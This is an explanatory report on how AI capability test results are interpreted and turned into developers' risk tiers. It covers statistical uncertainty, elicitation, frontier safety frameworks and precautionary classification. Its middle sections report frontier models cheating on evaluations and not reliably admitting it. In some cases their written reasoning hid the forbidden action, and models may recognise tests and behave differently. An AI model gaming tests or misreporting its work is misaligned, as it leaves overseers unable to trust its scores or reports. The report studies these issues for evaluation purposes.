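The interval alone is enough for a rough estimate of the probability that AI helps at all:

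1. Take logarithms, so that halving and doubling are equally far from no effect. The interval now runs from −0.30 to 0.96, and its midpoint is 0.33.
2. Assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is about 0.32.
3. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, has a logarithm of 0. This is about one standard deviation below the midpoint, and about 85% of a bell curve lies above that point.

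The estimate is approximate, but Hong and colleagues get 85.5% from their full model. For the three core tasks alone, they get 77.8%. The same shortcut gives about a 13% chance that AI access at least doubles success on a typical task. In the words of ICD 203 and the IPCC, these probabilities become:

| Claim about AI access | Approximate probability | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises success on a typical task | 85% | very likely | likely |
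| It raises success on the core tasks | 78% | likely | likely |
| It at least doubles success on a typical task | 13% | very unlikely | unlikely |

"No significant difference" and "probably some help" are therefore both accurate summaries of the trial. An official who reads only the first may think the researchers ruled out a benefit. Someone who reads only "very likely" may miss that the benefit is probably modest. The IPCC also normally reserves likelihood words for findings held with high confidence, and one unplanned analysis of a small trial probably doesn't meet that standard.

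The results for individual tasks mostly favour AI access, though a single figure can make the evidence look clearer than it is. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The difference was therefore statistically significant only when the researchers excluded people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which is consistent with a small benefit that was seldom enough for anyone to finish.

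### Errors that more attempts cannot reduce

A participant can also use a good model badly. In the trial, 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues think their results may underestimate what more proficient beginners could achieve, and warn against using them as an estimate of worst-case risk. The results also don't cover models released since the summer of 2025. A much larger trial with the same models and the same four hours of AI training for participants would have given a narrower interval, but the result would have had the same limitations.

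Weak elicitation causes similar errors in automated tests. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each task in its main set of cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI acknowledges that the tests understate what models can do because of this limit and the simple supporting software. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. In the cyber ranges, where the limit was 100 million tokens, scores were still rising when the models reached that limit.

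Too much tuning can instead make a score too high. If testers try many prompts and report the best score on the same questions, part of that score comes from the prompt happening to suit those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises testers to tune their setup on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result.

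This precaution increases sampling error. A test with 100 questions would leave 20 to 30 for the final score, and if the model fails them all, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 10–15% on its success rate. According to the network's guidance, the number of questions matters more than the percentages, so a large test can keep back more of them.

A test can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks every time, and AISI lacks tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail. By the same reasoning as for zero successes, six out of six is compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on similar tasks. Human completion times were measured for just over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the rest.

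A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Some models write out their reasoning, which testers can check for remarks about the test. The International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and that there is no established way to measure this yet. If recognition changes the model's behaviour on every run, repeating the test will make the misleading score look more precise.

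Flawed tasks are sometimes easier to find. AISI accidentally set up one cyber test so that no model could solve it. If nobody had noticed, every failure would have counted as evidence that the model lacked the skill. Companies that host models can also supply a weaker version because of a configuration error. The International Network recommends comparing early results with published scores and reading transcripts, especially of failed attempts.

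### One model and three scores

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, carries out long software tasks. METR expresses this ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

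METR found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's score depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
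|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The standard rule gives an interval of 5–40 hours, which contains neither of the other two estimates. The interval covers sampling error assuming the rule is right, so it cannot show how much the estimate depends on the choice of rule.

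None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it never showed. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

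The rule also changes how the model ranks. Transformer notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour score is far higher, but METR considers its tasks unreliable at that length. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion might think it came from the time-horizon test.

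AISI looked for cheating more systematically in July. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model's shortcut to its goal as cheating if the shortcut is outside the task's scope or breaks the task's explicit rules. Each of the five models had 475 test runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with attempted cheating as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

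With 475 runs per model, sampling error is much smaller than in the cyber ranges. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the cheating rate would be about 10–16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6–11% for Claude Mythos Preview. These intervals overlap slightly, but if the two models cheated equally often, a gap this large would occur only about 1–2% of the time. Overlapping intervals therefore do not prove that two results are the same. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance. Repeated runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider.

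These figures are also lower bounds, because AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and it may have missed some cases. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked about their behaviour. The Decoder reports that in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, its written reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action.

The cheating rates count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI says that its staff review the transcripts of all its published capability evaluations, and that as far as they know no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Such a review can remove the cases that staff recognise. METR says that cheating rates can depend on how the instructions are worded, so a rate from one set of tests may not apply to another.

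### What evaluators should report

NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and covering how to choose a test, run it, and analyse and report the results. The International Network's document, which builds on this draft, tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run each question several times, and calculate beforehand how many questions they need. It also suggests matching the summary statistic to the purpose, for example by using worst-case results in a risk assessment where an average would hide rare but dangerous successes.

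*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, notes that public rankings of AI models typically leave out uncertainty. It calculates an interval for each model and counts how many models are statistically indistinguishable from the one in first place. An official choosing a model could treat that whole group as tied.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* surveyed studies on bias in hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. Only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability. Tests for dangerous capabilities have different authors and readers, so their reporting could be better or worse.

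Publishing the counts would help a lot. A reader can work out the 10% limit from "no successes in 30 attempts", but not from "the model did not succeed", which leaves out the number of attempts. To judge the errors that no interval covers, readers also need to know how large a budget the testers gave the model, whether they read the transcripts, and how the score changes under another reasonable scoring rule.

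## How test results are turned into a risk tier

After testers have counted a model's successes and calculated the intervals, the developer still has to decide which tier the model belongs in. Large developers do this in roughly seven steps, from imagining an attack to choosing the safeguards. Only one of these steps is a measurement, and all of them involve debatable choices.

### From threat scenario to safeguards

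The process begins with a threat scenario, a short story based on experts' opinions. It describes an attacker, a harm, and the obstacle that currently keeps the attacker from causing that harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, includes a scenario about new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The obstacle is that the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

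A danger without a written scenario has no threshold and may not be tested for. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

The developer uses the scenario to write a threshold, which describes what a model would have to do to remove the obstacle. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The policy does not define how much help is significant. If a model raised the share of such people who could succeed from 1% to 2%, one reader would call that a doubling and another a rise of one percentage point.

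Testers can't let novices build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a safer task on which performance should correlate with the dangerous ability. This step starts with the threshold and produces a score. As in the laboratory-troubleshooting example from the first section, a pass may be only minor evidence of danger. Developers choose their own proxies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 policy, notes that the policy gives no details of the tests.

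Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified some tests in advance. The company stopped doing this in 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Since then its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold.

A model can improve between one round of testing and the next, so developers also set a warning level on the proxy test, below the score they would expect from a model at the threshold. They use their judgment to decide how far below. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, but the company dropped the number a year later because it could not confidently predict the right buffer.

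A warning level is of little use once models have passed it, because later models will usually pass it too. The decision then depends mostly on expert judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The experts turn scores, transcripts and specialists' opinions into a written argument. At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. The board and an oversight trust must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

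This step can be very quick. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded one night in August that it could not rule out its highest cyber tier for Astra, then an unreleased model, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests.

The tier determines the safeguards. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" tier in biology needs tighter security, plus protections against misuse before outsiders can use it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 policy did not yet specify the response to "Critical", the tier above. The people who assign a tier usually know how much of a burden it will place on the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power.

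Few decisions in the current frameworks follow automatically from test results. SaferAI wants developers to pair each measurable sign of risk, in advance, with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For example, a developer could commit that if a model scores above 60% on a certain biology test, its filters must stop at least 99% of a standard set of attacks. If the filters could not reach 99%, the developer would have to pause.

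### The developers' scales

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels in each area: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open up unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI designated Critical.

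Anthropic introduced numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023. Most models at the time were ASL-2, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people make weapons of mass destruction. A level could at first refer to either a model or a set of safeguards, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. Anthropic stopped defining future levels when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, because it found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid, but it still calls its current protections ASL-3.

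The current policy has four thresholds. One concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one concerns automated research, and two concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards call the last two CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (new weapons). Documents about a single model may therefore use both "CB-1", which describes what the model can do, and "ASL-3", which describes the protections around it.

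Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) groups these with the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds as triggers for stronger controls. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind pairs its critical capability levels with "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests. An alert means a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

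Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones under a framework it published with Concordia AI in 2025. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and crossing a red line calls for suspending development or release. The zone depends on what a model can do, where it will run and who might misuse it, so it is closer to a rating of risk than OpenAI's levels are.

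The table paraphrases the biological and cyber thresholds of the three American developers.

| Tier | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Finds unknown flaws and develops ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step |
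| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | No threshold |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replaces the scarce specialist that a well-resourced team would need for a new catastrophic weapon | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

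OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 look similar, and a model that reaches one is probably near the other. But OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, while the current wording of CB-1 has no baseline year, though Anthropic's 2024 version used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline. CB-1 also covers using the weapon, whereas High covers only making it.

The upper tiers differ more. A model that ran a laboratory by itself and produced a known, regulated virus would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical but might still be below CB-2, which covers only new weapons. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which depends partly on how many attackers would try. A model could therefore cross that level because more people would attempt an attack, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

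OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber tier. Anthropic has no cyber tier to compare with it, and no cyber score could move a Claude model into a higher tier under its policy. A Claude model was the first to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, but an official who saw no cyber tier for Claude might conclude that the model was harmless in this area.

### Combining several results

A single tier can depend on many tests, so their results have to be combined. Toh and Jain propose deciding who may use a system by rating it separately for capability, autonomy, the consequences of its field of use, and purpose and safety, then giving it the highest tier that any of the four ratings indicates. A product for schools would therefore go into the top tier if it could act alone for long periods.

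The main alternative is to average the test scores. In an invented example where higher scores mean more danger, tier 2 starts at 50 and tier 3 at 75.

| Model | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Average | Tier by average | Tier by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 3 | 3 |

Model A is the safest of the three by average score, but by highest score it is in the top tier and B is the safest. Averaging lets A's low cyber score offset its high biology score, so A's low average would do little to reassure an official worried about a pandemic. Using the highest score avoids this problem, but it puts A and C in the same tier even though C is dangerous in three areas.

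Taking the highest score also produces more false alarms as the number of tests grows. If each score has a 5% chance of wrongly reaching tier 3, a safe model has a 14% chance of ending up there with three independent scores and a 40% chance with ten. Adding tests therefore makes a model more likely to move up a tier even if it hasn't changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly judge each area separately instead of combining them. They still have to combine results within an area, where one test may suggest danger and another may not. Some thresholds also specify how to combine conditions. For example, OpenAI's Critical tier for biology has two conditions joined by "or", so a model needs to meet only one.

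Several independent arguments can also justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Suppose someone starts at even odds, and each "unlikely" claim would by itself lower the probability to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" claim to 30%. Together, four independent claims would lower it to about 1%, but if they all depended on the same tests, the right answer might be barely below 20%.

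### A dashboard with two settings

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present a dashboard that lets users switch between rules for combining results and see how the ratings change. They tested 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 public safety benchmarks. Each model was given each question in several altered forms, such as a paraphrase, a more casual wording, or a long workplace scenario containing the same request. Scores run up to 100, and here a higher score means safer behaviour.

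The dashboard's average setting counts a model's scores on every altered form of a question, while its worst-case setting averages only the model's lowest score on each question. Every model scores about 15 to 37 points lower in the worst-case setting.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
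| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-oss-120b swap places, but the gap between them is under one point in both settings and could easily be noise. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 have nearly equal averages, but Llama is more than 14 points behind in the worst case because its behaviour depends much more on how someone words the request. No model on the list moves by more than two places. The choice of rule therefore affects the grades much more than the ranking, and a tier with a fixed cut-off depends on the grade.

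The "worst case" score is still an average over questions, so a model that behaved perfectly on 99 questions and terribly on one would get about 99. The score also depends on how many altered forms of each question the testers try. If a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time, independently for each form, then with five forms all five answers are safe for only 59% of the questions, and its score falls from 90 to 59. With ten forms it would be 35.

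Badly altered questions also distort the result more under a worst-case rule than under an average, because a single faulty question may determine the result. In a blind check of 96 altered questions, a human rater found that 83% still tested the same harm as the original. For questions about manipulation, the figure was 67%.

Users can also choose how much a model's general capability counts against it. If s is the safety score, c the capability score and w the weight on capability, the dashboard calculates

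score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

With no weight on capability, a capable model with s = 80 and c = 50 leads a weaker one with s = 70 and c = 20 by 80 to 70. With equal weight (w = 0.5), the capable model trails by 63 to 75. There is no correct weight. Someone who wants to know how a model responds to harmful requests should set it near zero, while someone who worries about what happens when the safeguards fail may want it higher.

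### Words without measures

SaferAI's review scored all twelve developers below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer is willing to accept. SaferAI wants developers to state this as a probability and a severity. It found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Developers can't fix this problem just by copying each other, because a company that adopted the best practices in the industry would still score 54% overall and only 39% for risk analysis, the part that includes risk tolerance.

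These percentages reflect a demanding standard. SaferAI took its 65 criteria from a framework that some of its own researchers had helped write, and that draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice. It scored whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. The reviewers consider low scores natural for such a young field. The review predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

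Some companies do define "severe." OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's definition for CB-2 is events at least comparable to COVID-19. Both definitions specify how bad the outcome must be, but not how probable it can become before the company considers the risk too high.

SaferAI's case for a stated risk tolerance is a good reason to publish even a rough figure. Without one, a company sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't see when it becomes more lenient. A developer could object that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic well enough to set a limit. As the previous section showed, thirty failed attempts at a task can't even exclude a 10% success rate, so a limit of one in a million would look precise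 and mean very little. SaferAI's argument doesn't depend on that level of precision, though.

### A threshold with a number in it

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, even though the threshold includes a number. One way to cross it is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. The trend must also look likely to lead to further acceleration.

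Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain per year, or ninefold in total, so two years of progress is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still contributes a factor of 3, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in a single year.

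METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The threshold of 2 is inside that interval and close to the estimate, so on this evidence alone, the chance that the true figure was above 2 was roughly one half.

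In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the stronger claim that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

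Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner found the statement in a filing for the company's planned share offering (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic had based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

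As Zinner points out, both documents can be right, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. But an official who read only the system card would have concluded that the threshold had not yet been reached.

### Scales that change

Anthropic had revised this threshold twice earlier in 2026. In April it clarified that "double" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research a great deal but other sources of progress slowed down, so that the overall rate of progress stayed the same. The company logged both changes publicly and admitted that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

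It can be difficult to tell a revision from a misunderstanding, as an older dispute shows. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model would reach ASL-3 if it passed more than half of certain tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus used five such tasks and described the pass mark as only a "yellow line", or warning level. A critic accused the company of quietly downgrading its threshold.

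In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the critic's 2024 forum post, an Anthropic employee said that staff used "red line" for the dangerous ability itself and "yellow line" for the score at which they could no longer rule that ability out. No model had crossed either line. Another participant went through the documents and concluded that the policy's threshold applied to the whole type of task, while the yellow line applied only to the five examples, and the critic withdrew the accusation.

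The same participant found another problem that still matters for any warning level. The five tasks did not seem easier than the type they came from. If a model can pass exactly half of all such tasks, it has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer out of five. An alarm that needs three passes would fail to go off half the time for a model already at the red line. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, which makes the alarm more sensitive, but nobody showed that this was enough.

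Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed the effect of a threshold. The company had previously promised to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. It promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures.

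Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. That could be true, but acting on it makes the tier less informative. An official can no longer infer from "threshold crossed" that the recommended safeguards are in place, and has to check the latest risk report.

OpenAI has also changed its scale. The 2023 version had four levels, and the 2025 version kept only the top two, High and Critical, because OpenAI wanted each level to correspond to specific commitments. It removed persuasion as a category, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and would be handled through other policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion partly calls for a response from society, but did not think this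 relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

OpenAI's current framework no longer has a persuasion category or a "Medium" level, so nobody can use it to compare a newer model with GPT-4o's "Medium" rating for persuasion, discussed in the first section. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again.

SaferAI found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation if there is no change log. Frequent revision does have a good defence, because nobody knows yet which safeguards will matter most, and binding a company to a detailed list could waste its effort. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* first criticised Anthropic's new security standard as too vague, then changed position after another commenter's objection. Its revised view is that a broader promise works better, but a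 strong version needs outside auditors to check it.

### Claude Mythos 5 and CB-2

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

The two statements are compatible. To cross CB-2, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, so that a well-resourced team could go from designing a new weapon to using it without recruiting one. A model could save such a team months of work, which is significant help, and still fall below the threshold because it can't replace the specialist.

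Anthropic's own text indicates that the model would be of more than a little use to a well-funded weapons programme, but someone who read only "CB-2 not crossed" would probably think otherwise. The tier records only whether the threshold was crossed, so a model that offered such a team no help at all would get the same result.

The threshold's history makes this harder to interpret. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before the card came out, it adopted the current wording, which is about replacing a specialist. Anthropic said the new wording matched the threat better, but Mythos 5 sounds much closer to the earlier description.

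Outsiders can't tell from the tier whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold under its previous wording. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its judgement under both versions whenever it assesses a model soon after changing a threshold. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to keep Mythos 5 below it. The company announced the change openly, and replacing the scarcest expert is a reasonable concern.

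## "Cannot rule out" and precautionary classification

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but developers often can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on. Their tests may show that the model is above it, show that it is below (a rule-out), or leave the question open. Because a threshold separates only two tiers, a developer has to put the open cases into one of them.

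### The burden of proof

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a 20% success rate on some hacking task, and its model succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 5% to 24%. The model is probably below the threshold, but the tests haven't established that. Its tier therefore depends on whether the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold or that it is above it.

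| Finding | Tier if the developer must prove the model is above | Tier if the developer must prove the model is below |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be above | Higher | Higher |
| Open | Lower | Higher |
| Shown to be below | Lower | Lower |

The burden of proof also affects how thoroughly a developer wants to test. If a model stays in the lower tier until someone proves it dangerous, a developer who wants that tier has a reason to test as little as possible. If the developer must prove that the model is below the threshold, weak tests leave it in the higher tier. In the example, 36 successes in 300 attempts would give the same 12% rate with an interval of about 9% to 16%, which would rule out the higher tier. In real cases, though, more attempts would rarely settle the question, because most of the doubt is about how well success at a safe proxy task predicts success at the dangerous one.

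Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply stronger protections to any model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

Scoring rules can also shift the burden of proof. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed its biology threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so a model cannot appear incapable just because it declined to help.

### When precaution is worth the cost

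A simple rule from decision theory shows when a developer should put an open case in the higher tier. Suppose the safeguards cost c whether or not the model is dangerous, and avert an expected harm of L if the model is above the threshold. If p is the probability that it is above, the safeguards avert p × L on average. They are worth having when this exceeds their cost:

p × L > c, or p > c/L

With c = 1 and L = 50, the break-even probability is 1/50, or 2%. If the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 5%, the safeguards avert 2.5 units of harm on average and cost 1. If the chance is 1%, they avert only 0.5 units on average, which is less than they cost.

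The cost includes computing power and the legitimate work that the safeguards block. L covers only the harm the safeguards prevent, so filters that stopped half as much harm would raise the break-even point to 4%.

If a model has a 3% chance of being above the threshold, an intelligence analyst using ICD 203 would say there was "almost no chance" that it had crossed it. The developer should still put the model in the higher tier. If the developer classified 100 such models this way, about 97 of them would be below the threshold.

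A precautionary tier therefore reflects the developer's policy for cases of doubt. It doesn't mean the developer thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold. Without figures for c and L, a reader cannot work out the probability from the tier, because "High as a precaution" is compatible with both a 3% and a 60% chance.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". The relevant threshold was an earlier version of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

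The new model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a related but less capable model, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

Anthropic had made much of the decision before it had this evidence. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they became mandatory and to start improving them early. Practice with the safeguards is useful even if the model turns out to be harmless. This partly offsets their drawbacks, so under the rule a lower probability of danger is enough to justify them.

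Anthropic added filters that monitor what users send and what the model writes, at first only for biological weapons, and protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. It ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4, and reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

*Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) examines a passage from the risk report Anthropic published nine months later, in February 2026. By then Anthropic was applying ASL-3 protections to every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Claude Opus 4, but it still reported significant uncertainty about how much risk these models posed. It was thus using Claude Opus 4 as a reference point for later models without having settled which side of the threshold that model was on.

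### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain". OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

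OpenAI argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that each new one was slightly better. No single improvement looked important, but OpenAI believed that several together could move a model into High.

The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the model scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two would compare on a random set.

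Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse requests. They found it substantially helpful for graduate students and for researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings neither show nor rule out that the model could help a novice enough to matter. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which gave novices models from about the same time, also left this question open.

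OpenAI activated its safeguards for High models, including refusals, filters and expert review of suspicious requests. In August it gave gpt-5-thinking, a model in the GPT-5 family, the same classification in almost the same wording.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company "cannot rule out the possibility that it is in fact Cyber High". The model was the first to pass the warning levels, called canary thresholds, that OpenAI sets on three tests. OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so the results left open whether the model had reached that tier.

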